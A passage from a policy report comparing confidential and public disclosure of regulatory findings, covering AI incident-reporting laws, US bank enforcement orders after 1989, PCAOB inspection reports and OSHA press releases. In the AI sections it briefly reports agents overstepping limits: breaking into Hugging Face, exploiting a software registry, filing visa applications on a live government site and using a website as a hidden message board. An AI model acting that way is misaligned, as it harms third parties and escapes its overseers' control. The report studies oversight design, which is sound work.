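| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training-data summary; some summaries of frameworks and model reports | Technical documents, full frameworks and model reports, incident reports | Only if the Commission publishes them or the company goes to court |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, reports on new models, anonymised incident information from 2027 | Summaries of risks from internal use, individual incident reports | Yes, through a court case |
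| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework, reports on new models, annual report by the new office | Individual incident reports | Yes, through a court case |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly as in California, by OpenAI's account | Broadly as in California, by OpenAI's account | Probably, if the state has to sue |

### Federal plans to tell Congress or the White House

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees whenever it received a report of a serious incident, according to De Mooy. California lets its officials decide whether to notify legislators. Automatic notice would be an improvement even if the public were not told. After the June order on Anthropic's models, House members had to write to the Commerce Secretary to find out what the government knew.

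Two other proposals would go further. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require public disclosures, independent audits and security tests. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At the highest rate, the penalty for one violation would reach California's maximum in four days.

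OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the state ones. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws before the federal system is ready, there could be a period with no working rules. During that period, developers would have no duty to publish a framework or to send regulators confidential reports.

The White House is setting up its own process for developers to report incidents to the government. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, three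 agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

### Do companies report more in confidence?

It is reasonable to think that confidentiality encourages developers to report incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have broken into another company's computers and nobody else has noticed. If a report to the regulator will soon reach the newspapers, the developer could lose customers by reporting and may lose nothing by staying silent. Keeping the report confidential removes much of that risk. The Commission's reporting form offers a little more reassurance by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

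Europe's experience so far does not support the theory. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office in confidence but did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

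OpenAI could hardly have hidden the incident it did report. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Publicity also seems to have made OpenAI more open in September. Within a week of the researchers' publication about RubyGems, OpenAI disclosed further cases of models misbehaving and announced a system for reporting them faster.

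This is only one company, and something other than confidentiality may explain what it did. The Act does not make clear how bad an incident must be to count as serious, so OpenAI may have read the duty to report narrowly. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Until 2 August 2026, the Commission also could not fine a company for failing to report.

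Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is evidence against a strong form of the theory, because the company told both the government and the public. But the incident was more embarrassing than harmful, since the department processed none of the applications. A company might behave differently if its model had hurt someone.

Aviation provides better evidence. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report near misses in confidence and without punishment, and reports rose from a handful a year to hundreds in the first year. But Denmark also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from confidentiality. The controllers were also individuals afraid of losing their jobs, whereas an AI company consults its lawyers before deciding whether to report and may care more about the size of the fine.

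Few places have had such rules for AI long enough to compare them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Because the reports are secret, the theory is also hard to test. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements. Regulators may have received many more reports in confidence, or almost none.

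Regulators could show whether confidential reporting is useful, without naming anyone, by publishing how many reports they received and how many concerned incidents that were not already public. If most did, the reports would be giving regulators information they could not get from public sources. California's first annual report could include both numbers, although the reporting threshold is so high that the total may be close to zero.

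## Bank penalties before and after they became public in 1989

Confidential reporting of AI incidents is too new for anyone to know what publicity would change, but American banking has a longer record. Regulators have been able to issue formal orders against unsafe banks since 1966, but they did not routinely announce these orders until August 1989. Since then, the law has required them to publish every final order, so researchers can compare how regulators, depositors and banks behaved before and after the change.

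Most of these orders instruct a bank to fix a problem, for example by raising more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer), stopping a kind of risky lending or tightening its controls. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019), an early draft of the main study of the 1989 change, reports that fewer than a quarter of the banks that received an order also had to pay a penalty. For most banks, then, the most expensive part of an order may have been the reaction of depositors and investors.

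### How publication became law

In February 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and at the time supervised about 8,850 banks, proposed to name every bank and bank official it took formal action against. The FDIC (1985) argued that the riskiest banks tend to pay the highest interest rates and so attract money that would be safer elsewhere. It said that if depositors knew which banks were in trouble, they could discipline those banks themselves, and the government would need fewer rules.

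The agency received 768 letters about the proposal, mostly from bankers, and only 57 supported it. Many bankers feared that an announcement would make depositors rush to withdraw their money. The FDIC (1985) replied in May that fewer than 400 banks were under formal orders, and that many of those banks already had to disclose the orders. It added that bankers had wrongly predicted a similar loss of confidence when regulators began publishing figures on bad loans. A bank could also avoid publicity by correcting its problems before the agency had to issue an order.

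The FDIC's board adopted the policy unanimously, but it would not publish charges before deciding a case, because the accused might be innocent. It would also keep informal agreements private, because banks under them usually had less serious problems and were more willing to fix them.

The policy was supposed to start in January 1986, but the chairman who had championed it left, and his successor wanted to move together with the other bank regulators. The FDIC postponed the start by six months (FDIC 1985) and had postponed it twice more by December 1986 (FDIC 1986). In June 1987 it issued joint proposals with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that contained no general duty to disclose orders (FDIC and OCC 1987). The rule the FDIC adopted that December let it require disclosure case by case (FDIC 1987).

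Congress revived the idea after hundreds of thrifts (savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages) had failed. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which President George H. W. Bush signed on 9 August 1989, required bank regulators to publish every final order and every change or termination of an order.

Secrecy before 1989 was only partial. Since 1976 the FDIC had released the text of its orders to anyone who asked under FOIA, but its practice was to delete the names first. A depositor in 1984 could have learned that the FDIC issued 125 cease-and-desist orders that year, but not whether his own bank had received one. The 1989 change therefore mostly tests the effect of naming offenders, as opposed to publishing cases with the names removed.

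### What happened to regulators and banks

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) is the published version of the study. Kleymenova and Tomy first requested the secret orders from the FDIC and the National Archives under FOIA, without success. They then noticed that the 1989 law also required regulators to publish terminations. If a regulator lifted a 1988 order in 1991, the termination notice revealed the bank's name, the type of order and its original date. The researchers compared banks that had received secret orders with banks that received public ones up to 1997, and with similar banks that received none.

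They found that after the change, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on public information, such as a bank's reported losses. Uninsured deposits fell at banks that received orders. Capital ratios (capital as a share of assets) and loan quality improved, but banks failed faster. The effect sizes in the table come from the 2019 draft and from a 2020 draft that Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* summarised. The drafts used somewhat different sets of orders and give different estimates.

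| Finding | Size in the drafts |
|---|---|
| More orders | About five times as likely for a bank with similar finances (2019) |
| More weight on bad loans | A bank with many bad loans went from 1.27 to 1.81 times as likely as a bank with few to receive an order (2019), or from 1.48 to 1.75 times (2020) |
| Longer, more formulaic orders | 46% more words, and 5.5 more years of education needed to understand them (2020) |
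| Lower uninsured deposits | Down 24.9% compared with similar banks that had no order (2019) |
| Better capital ratios | Up by 0.4 to 1 percentage point (2019), or about 1 point (2020) |
| Faster failure | 74% faster, or nearly nine months earlier (2020) |

The 24.9% figure compares banks with and without orders after 1989, so it may partly reflect other troubles that drive depositors away from banks that receive orders. Kleymenova and Tomy compared banks under public orders with banks under secret ones and found that total deposits fell by a further 3.2% to 7% under public orders, depending on how they matched the banks. This much smaller range is a better estimate of what publicity added.

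Some of even that smaller fall may have happened because banks under orders to reduce their risks chose to shrink, rather than because depositors fled. In the comparison of banks with and without orders, insured deposits also fell, by 15%, although their owners had little to fear. But uninsured deposits fell considerably more, as one would expect if people who could lose money were paying attention.

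It is less clear how depositors heard about the orders. Local newspapers covered only about 10% of them. The 2022 article reports that uninsured deposits fell more at banks whose orders made the news, but in the 2019 draft this effect appeared only after the authors adjusted for the banks' size, profits and cash.

The more surprising finding is that bank regulators acted sooner and brought more cases once penalties became public, even though publicity could expose them to lawsuits and to blame for a run. They probably did so because they did not want to be caught having done nothing about a bank that later failed. Pozen's theory predicts instead that officials with a wider audience will act more slowly and document their decisions better. The regulators did write more, but much of the extra text was boilerplate.

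Regulators' growing reliance on published figures could be a drawback. An examiner who reads a bank's loan files learns things that its published accounts do not show, which is a large part of what makes examinations useful. If regulators act mainly on figures that the public can check, they may protect their reputations but miss problems that only they could have found. But the evidence for this shift weakened between drafts, as the 2020 estimate was half as large as the 2019 one.

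### Missing orders and the savings and loan crisis

The method of finding secret orders misses those lifted before the 1989 change, such as one issued in 1985 and lifted in 1988, because nobody published a termination notice for them. Kleymenova and Tomy reasoned that orders usually lasted two to four years, so they used only the last four years before the change and expected to catch most orders from that period.

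The 2019 draft appears to have missed many orders from before the 1989 change. It identified only about 200 from that period, from all the bank regulators together. But the FDIC lawyer Arthur Beamon told Congress in 1990 that his agency alone had begun 236 formal actions in 1987 and 223 in 1988. Some of these were against individuals, and some may never have led to an order. Undercounting orders from the secret period exaggerates the increase that followed, so the true increase was probably less than fivefold.

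The same gap could exaggerate how much faster banks failed after orders became public. Suppose two banks received orders on the same day in 1986, and one failed in 1987 while the other survived until 1991. Only the second could have left a termination notice after 1989. The sample of secret orders therefore contains too few quick failures, which makes failure under secrecy look slower. The 2020 draft adds orders from 1983 and 1984, collected by hand at the National Archives. Their inclusion doesn't depend on how long the bank survived, so they reduce the problem, but they cover only two years.

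The savings and loan crisis could instead explain the increase in orders, because regulators issue more orders when more banks are in trouble, and many were in trouble around 1990. Kleymenova and Tomy compared banks of similar size in the same county, which would have faced much the same local economy. They also repeated the main analysis with orders from 1994 to mid-1998 in place of those from the years just after 1989, and got similar results.

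FIRREA also raised fines and widened regulators' powers, and Beamon told Congress that he expected more cases for those reasons. The authors tried to account for how closely regulators were watching each bank, using its distance from the regulator's office and how lenient its state's regulators were. The public orders still came more often, but the authors conceded in 2019 that they could not completely rule out the effect of the regulators' new resources.

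The comparison of counties deals with this problem better. The new powers applied everywhere, but an order was more likely to become local news in a county with many newspapers for its population. In the 2020 draft, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in such counties, relative to the earlier period, and acted 31% faster. Missing orders could explain this only if more of them were missing from counties with many newspapers, and there is no obvious reason they would be. These counties may differ from others in unmeasured ways, but this is still the best evidence that publicity itself changed how regulators behaved.

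No comparable test supports the finding that banks failed faster. In 1991 Congress also required regulators to close banks quickly once their capital fell very low, which alone could have shortened the time between an order and a failure. Publicity probably hastened some collapses, but the nine-month estimate is much less reliable than the finding that regulators became more active.

### How a public order can start a run

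A bank is unusually vulnerable to bad news because it lends money for years but promises to repay its depositors on demand. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans, $92 million in deposits and $8 million in capital. If it can wait for its borrowers to repay, it can repay every depositor. If it must sell all the loans this week and buyers offer 85 cents on the dollar, it raises $85 million and is $7 million short. Depositors who withdraw first are repaid in full, but the last may lose money. So each depositor has a reason to withdraw as soon as he thinks the others might, even if he believes the bank is sound.

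Deposit insurance removes that reason to withdraw for anyone below the limit, now $250,000 per depositor at each bank. An official announcement that a bank is unsafe may still set off a run by depositors above the limit. The fear can also spread to other banks, known as contagion, because depositors may assume that banks with similar loans have similar problems. Kleymenova and Tomy studied the banks that received orders, and their findings do not show whether publicity also caused withdrawals from healthy banks.

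The same arithmetic may explain how banks could look safer and still fail sooner. If depositors at the imaginary bank gradually withdraw $20 million, and it pays them with $20 million of repaid loans, its capital stays at $8 million but its assets fall to $80 million. Its capital ratio rises from 8% to 10% without any new investment. The bank has more protection against bad loans, but it has lost a fifth of its assets and the interest they earned.

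A quick failure can be better than a slow one, because a hopeless bank that stays open can go on losing money, and the insurance fund eventually pays for much of the loss. When the FDIC adopted its publication policy in May 1985, it predicted fewer and less costly failures. The 2020 draft found that banks under public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks under secret ones, which does not fit the prediction of fewer failures. The difference may partly reflect regulators choosing banks more accurately, since the 2019 draft found that they had become more likely to issue orders to banks that were going to fail anyway. The study cannot separate hopeless banks that closed sooner from banks that could have recovered if the order had stayed secret.

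### Could an AI company suffer a run?

An AI company's customers can also leave quickly, since a business that uses its model over the internet can often switch to another company's within days. But a customer who leaves does not take money that the company owes to others, and those who stay still have a working model, so they have no reason to leave merely because they expect others to.

Anthropic survived the 18-day shutdown of its two most powerful models in June 2026, partly because it had other models to sell. A bank that refused to repay its depositors for 18 days would probably never reopen.

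Investors in an AI company are somewhat like depositors in a bank. A company that spends more than it earns regularly needs new money, and investors may hold back because they expect others to. If a regulator announced a serious violation during a fundraising round, a company that could have fixed the problem might run out of cash. Employees who hold shares might leave for similar reasons. But investors who have already bought shares cannot demand their money back from the company, so it would usually have weeks or months to respond, while a large bank can lose its funding in a day.

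Contagion is also possible among AI companies. If one company's model turned out to have hidden a dangerous ability, customers might reasonably suspect other models built the same way. But another company could respond by testing its own model and publishing the result. A bank has no time during a run to prove that its loans are good, and even proof may not help if depositors expect each other to withdraw their money.

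Fear of runs is therefore a weak reason to keep a penalty against an AI company secret. At most, it might justify a short delay in publishing the penalty if the developer is small and has little cash, or if its sudden closure would disrupt a hospital or another essential service.

The finding about regulators applies more easily to AI, because it depends on officials caring about their reputations. If the European Commission had to announce every fine, it might bring cases sooner. It might also concentrate on incidents already in the newspapers, as its publicly known inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic have so far. It might then give too little attention to the results of its confidential tests.

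### What bank supervisors still keep secret

Today a depositor can look up formal orders. On 31 July 2026, for example, the FDIC (2026) published its June cases, naming a Tennessee bank with a new order and four banks whose orders it had lifted. The informal agreements that the FDIC exempted in 1985 remain private, as do examination reports, examiners' warnings to banks and each bank's rating from 1 (best) to 5. OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) gives the usual reason for this secrecy, that banks and examiners need to speak candidly.

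Regulators have also long argued that the public would misread examination reports, because they mix trivial faults with serious ones. In 2016 the FDIC's vice chairman, Thomas Hoenig, suggested a compromise in which large banks would disclose only significant findings, such as examiners' concerns about weak controls (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC’s Hoenig Calls for Disclosure of Large Bank Exam Info*, 2016). Regulators did not adopt his suggestion.

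When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve, which supervised it, disclosed the number seven weeks later in a review of its own failings. Federal Reserve staff had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement about the bank's risk management and had not finished it when the bank collapsed. Depositors would not have known about the agreement even if staff had finished it, because such agreements are private.

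About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its depositors had good reason to want those findings. Publishing them in 2022 might have forced the managers to act in time, or it might have started the run earlier. It might also have had little effect, because the bank's public accounts already showed large losses on its bonds and most depositors had not reacted. Secrecy did not prevent the run. The bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital, and depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day.

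The Federal Reserve's supervisors would probably have felt more pressure if outsiders had been able to see the unresolved findings accumulate. The FDIC's experience after 1989 suggests this, but publication does not guarantee active enforcement. Brookings Institution researchers counted an average of 341 enforcement actions a year by the three federal bank regulators in 2017–2019 and 263 a year in 2023–2025, Banking Dive reported. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42. The researchers could measure the decline because the actions are public, but nobody outside the agencies can do the same for informal agreements.

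The FDIC in June 2026 and the OCC in August proposed letting banks share this private material with affiliates, contractors and possible merger partners without asking permission each time. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that a national bank could show it to at most two potential partners per deal. Trade associations could also collect it from banks to use in lobbying or to combine in anonymous form. The OCC would stop referring to criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure, in response to a May 2025 executive order against treating regulatory offences as crimes.

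Depositors would gain much less. Both agencies would allow the release of supervisory records after 25 years, which would help historians but be too late to help someone deciding where to keep her savings. A customer with $1 million in a bank could not learn about its unresolved problems, although a company thinking of buying the bank could.

Examiners may also have fewer findings to keep secret. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC adopted standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The standards restrict both private warnings and enforcement actions, and are meant to move attention away from process and paperwork (Law360, *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said in October that the standards would focus supervision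 without weakening it. Outsiders can test that claim by counting formal orders, but they won't see which private warnings examiners decided not to send.

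## Inspections of accounting firms, published only if faults go unrepaired

American bank regulators publish their formal orders but keep examiners' warnings private. The regulator of accounting firms keeps some of its criticisms private for a year, then publishes any that the firm has not addressed.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board oversees the firms that audit the accounts of listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest at least once every three years.

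Its reports have two parts. Part I, which the public can read at once, describes individual audits that went wrong, for example because the firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains and supervises its auditors. The Act forbids the PCAOB from publishing a criticism in Part II if the firm deals with it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

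### From Deloitte's inspection to publication

The law, in the U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms*, and the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* set out the process. In the case of Deloitte, one of the four largest firms, it took more than four years:

1. Inspectors examine a selection of the firm's audits and its quality controls. They worked at 18 Deloitte offices between March and November 2007.
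2. The firm receives a draft and can dispute it. The board may revise the draft, and it attaches the firm's reply to the final report.
3. The board sends the report to state regulators and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB. It publishes Part I and withholds Part II. The 12 months start on the date of the report, and Deloitte's ran out on 19 May 2009.
4. The firm makes repairs and submits evidence of them. PCAOB staff recommend to the board, criticism by criticism, whether to accept the repair.
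5. If the board is not satisfied, it tells the firm, which has 30 days to ask the SEC for a private review.
6. If the firm doesn't ask, or the SEC doesn't object, the board publishes the criticisms. It published Deloitte's on 17 October 2011.

This was the first time the board had released such criticism of a large firm, according to the magazine CFO. According to the nine new pages, the auditors' support for important parts of an audit too often "consisted of management's views". Inspectors thought this might be partly due to a culture that tolerated relying on what a client's managers said.

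The faults at Deloitte were made public after 41 months rather than 12. The board would not tell Compliance Week what had happened in the meantime, and it stressed that publication did not reflect on any repairs Deloitte had made after the deadline. So investors learned in 2011 about faults from 2007, but not whether those faults still existed. Ernst & Young, which missed a deadline in July 2011, chose not to ask for an SEC review, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Exposes Further Problems with Ernst & Young Audits*.

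### Why a threat can work better than publication

In an invented example, inspectors find poor supervision at an accounting firm. Repairing it would cost $20 million, and news of it would cost the firm $50 million in lost business. If the PCAOB publishes the criticism at once, the firm loses the $50 million whether or not it makes the repair. If the repair would then win back only $10 million of that business, the firm has no financial reason to pay for it. If the PCAOB instead gives the firm time to make the repair and publishes only if it doesn't, the repair saves the whole $50 million, so the firm makes it.

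But delaying publication gives the firm less reason to avoid the fault in the first place. Suppose good supervision would have cost $15 million from the start, and inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing if it is missing. Under immediate publication, going without good supervision has an expected cost of $25 million, so the firm pays for it. Under the 12-month rule, the firm can go without it and spend $20 million on the repair only if inspectors notice. The expected cost is then $10 million, so the firm takes the risk.

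| | Publication at once | Publication after 12 months if unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | Firm prevents the fault | Firm takes the risk |
| After inspectors find the fault | Firm leaves it | Firm repairs it |

This design, called conditional disclosure, therefore suits faults that a firm did not foresee but works poorly against deliberate corner-cutting.

In August 2004 the PCAOB privately criticised quality controls at the four largest firms, and it later judged that all four had dealt with the criticisms in time. Its acting chairman, Bill Gradison, said in *Board Issues Releases on Process for Firms to Address Quality Control Criticisms* (2006) that this first experience "generally validates the premise" of the law. But the board was assessing its own process, and nobody outside could check the result because the criticisms stayed private. The board did publish a general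 summary of the firms' repairs, in areas such as partners' pay and the supervision of foreign affiliates, so smaller firms could learn from them.

Fear of lawsuits also gives accounting firms a reason to be more candid in private. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Privilege for Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Materials* cites a warning that firms may say less if people suing them could obtain their answers. Research by Nathan Lundstrom, described in the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), found that published inspection reports expose firms to litigation.

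### What happened to firms that missed the deadline

Researchers cannot test the 12-month rule directly, because the criticisms of firms that repair their faults stay secret and there is no similar group of firms whose criticisms the PCAOB published at once. They can study the firms that missed the deadline, but they disagree about whether publication hurt those firms.

Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, compared changes in firms' market share before and after publication with changes at other firms. After adjusting for the previous year's changes, they found no evidence that clients reacted to publication. Firms with criticised audit work had already lost market share after Part I appeared, and firms with criticised management had lost it after the 12 months for repairs ended but before the PCAOB published Part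 II. Buslepp and colleagues concluded that clients already knew what was in Part II. This contradicts earlier research, which found that Part II gave clients new information.

An accounting firm can show its private findings to a client's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor, but small shareholders have no such access. So the rule may keep the criticism from investors but not from the clients the firm fears losing.

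In *No news is bad news*, Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2018) studied the largest firms from 2007 to 2015. They measured effects from the end of the 12 months, because publication came one to four years later than expected. Audit fees eventually fell, which they interpreted as a loss of reputation. Over the same period, the quality of clients' accounts improved on two measures: restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, and abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that neither cash receipts nor normal business conditions explain. Fees rose three years after actual publication.

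The improvement began before publication, as one would expect if the threat of publication worked. But the PCAOB was also becoming more confrontational in those years, so the firms may have been responding to tougher inspectors in general. The later rise in fees could reflect either the firms' recovered reputations or the higher cost of better audits.

Smaller firms sometimes left the business. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published reports on firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, and found that the number of faults affected whether a firm gave up its registration. Investors gain if bad auditors leave, but that is a different result from repairing the faults.

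The private findings seem to identify real problems. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies*, which used the PCAOB's unpublished data, found that firms with more quality-control faults tended to do worse audits. Larger firms with more organisation-wide faults also spent more hours on each audit and earned less per hour, which gives them some reason to fix the faults even if they are never made public. These results also mean that the PCAOB is withholding information that investors could use.

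Publication has not led every firm to fix its faults. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* reports that the PCAOB released withheld criticisms of both firms for the fourth year in a row. Deloitte remained one of the four largest firms after the first of these criticisms became public, and a firm that has survived publication has less reason to fear it.

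### Disciplinary cases that stay secret until the end

When the PCAOB accuses a firm of breaking the rules, the Act keeps the whole case private for much longer. The board must hold its hearings in private unless it finds good cause to open them and the accused agrees. If the accused asks the SEC to review a penalty, the request automatically suspends the penalty, and the PCAOB cannot announce it until the suspension ends. The U.S. Code also exempts the board's investigation records from FOIA.

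A firm that expects to lose can therefore gain by contesting the charges. If it signs 20 audit opinions a year and its hearing and appeal take three years, it can sign 60 before its clients learn of the charges. Bloomberg Law's *An Introduction to the PCAOB Enforcement Program* confirms that an accused auditor may go on issuing opinions and winning clients who know nothing of the allegations. A PCAOB enforcement official said in Thomson Reuters' *Enforcement Staff Supports Legislation to Make PCAOB Disciplinary Proceedings Public* that even people who know they broke the rules have an incentive to keep litigating, "to keep the matter quiet as long as possible".

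The accounting profession replies that auditors depend on their reputation, so an unproven charge can end a career or destroy a firm. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest firms, collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002 over Enron, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years later. Senators have repeatedly introduced bills to open the hearings, without success. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chair Gensler Gives Ambiguous Response* attributes the bills' failure to lobbying by the profession and the largest firms.

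Andersen's fate is a good reason not to announce charges, but a weaker reason to hide a penalty the PCAOB has imposed after a hearing, because by then the firm has had a chance to answer the charges. If the PCAOB could publish the penalty then, noting any appeal, a firm could no longer keep it secret by appealing.

Firms that take the PCAOB to an ordinary court already have less protection. In August 2024 a federal judge ordered an anonymous auditor suing the board to identify itself, Law360 reported. A later ruling, quoted in June by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), held that the Act protects the documents and the contents of hearings but not the name of the accused.

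### Outsiders cannot tell how strict the board is

The PCAOB still has its legal powers. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51, and its fines halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board has kept working, however. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported the board's largest mass revocation ever that November, and a few days later the board announced five new enforcement units.

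Inspectors found serious faults in 8% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20% in 2024, according to results the board published in August 2026. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the overall fall would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The firms may have improved a great deal in one year, or the board or the SEC may have removed findings after the firms objected. Outsiders can't tell which, because the objections and reviews are confidential.

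Those figures come from Part I, which is public. A lenient board could accept weak repairs to the faults in Part II, and the public would see neither the faults nor the repairs. The board could reduce this problem by publishing how many criticisms it made of each large firm and how many repairs it accepted, though the law might need changing first. A sudden rise in accepted repairs would prompt questions from legislators.

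### A deadline for AI safety faults

An AI regulator could adapt the 12-month rule. If the EU's AI Office found that a developer often ignored alerts from the system that monitors its agents, the Office could tell the developer privately, set a deadline for fixing the problem, test the fix, and publish the criticism if the developer missed the deadline.

A year would usually be far too long to keep an AI developer's faults secret. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July 2026 and released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 75 days later, so a model could easily be replaced before its faults were published. People would also be using the faulty model in the meantime. Repairs can be quick. OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, and Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 within three weeks. Changing how a company supervises its staff and tests its models takes longer, so the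 deadline should depend on the fault.

| Fault | Possible deadline | What to publish if the developer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A working way round a model's safeguards | Two weeks | The model's name and the seriousness of the fault, but not the method |
| Ignored alerts or skipped safety tests | Three months | The criticism, without details that would help an attacker |
| A dangerous ability in an open model that people have already downloaded | None | A warning at once, because nobody can repair the copies |

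These periods are guesses, and the research on accounting firms cannot show how long they should be. It does suggest that the developer's business customers may hear of the fault first, if they are large enough to ask.

The first row also shows a limit that an AI regulator faces and the PCAOB does not. The board could publish its criticism of Deloitte's lack of scepticism almost in full because nobody could use it to harm others. An AI regulator that published an unrepaired jailbreak would punish the developer by endangering its users. It can credibly threaten to publish only the name and the seriousness of the fault. If the danger is grave, it would have to restrict the model rather than wait for the deadline.

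Developers could avoid or delay publication in two obvious ways. They could retire the faulty model and release a successor with the same weakness, so the deadline should apply to the fault and carry over to the next model. They could also appeal, and if an appeal suspends the deadline, as it can for an accounting firm, two weeks could become a year. The regulator should be able to publish on the original date and note that the developer disputes the finding, unless a judge orders it to wait.

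## Naming offenders: workplace safety and facial recognition

Starting in 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces for hazards, was supposed to send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press as soon as it fined a company about $40,000 or more, whatever the company did next. This was harsher than the treatment of accounting firms, which can keep inspectors' criticisms out of the newspapers by fixing their faults in time. Economist Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that after these press releases, other companies broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries.

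### Fines just above and just below $40,000

OSHA's usual threats, inspections and fines, were weak. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered. The average OSHA inspection between 2009 and 2012 led to a fine of about $4,600, according to an earlier draft of the study, Johnson (2017). David Michaels, who ran the agency for most of this period, called the press releases "regulation by shaming" and hoped they would deter other companies in the same industry and area.

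Until May 2009, each of OSHA's ten regional offices decided for itself what to announce. Some announced almost nothing, but the office for the Southeast already issued press releases about fines of $40,000 or more. In April 2009, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 for violations such as missing guardrails, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day. The next month, headquarters told seven offices to issue press releases for penalties of at least $40,000 and set the threshold at $45,000 for the other three. Only about 1% of inspections led to a penalty that large.

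Comparing the neighbours of companies that OSHA named with the neighbours of companies it did not would be misleading, because OSHA named the worst offenders, and dangerous workplaces may cluster in the same towns. Comparing the neighbours of companies just above and just below the cutoff for press releases can avoid this problem. Suppose OSHA fines one factory $39,000 and another $41,000. The two are probably about equally dangerous, and the difference in fines may depend on which inspector visited. But the second factory is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. If workplaces near it then become safer than workplaces near the first, the press release is the most likely reason.

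This reasoning fails if someone can push a fine to one side of the cutoff. Employers had no reason to try, because OSHA never told them about it. An inspector could have added a few thousand dollars to a fine to get a company he disliked into the papers, but Johnson found no unusual clustering of fines on either side. Companies just above and just below the cutoff also had similar records. When he tested other amounts as the cutoff, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, fines above $40,000 made a difference only in New England and the Southeast, where the regional offices already used that cutoff.

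### How much safer the neighbours became

The regional offices often ignored the rule. A fine just above the cutoff was only 24 percentage points more likely to lead to a press release than one just below it. In the appendix to the published study, Johnson finds that fines just above the cutoff were followed by 0.40 fewer violations per inspection over the next three years at workplaces in the same industry within 5 km, compared with fines just below it. To estimate the effect of a press release itself, he divides 0.40 by 0.24, which gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% fall from the average of 2.3.

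| Workplaces in the same industry within | Fewer violations per inspection after a press release | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
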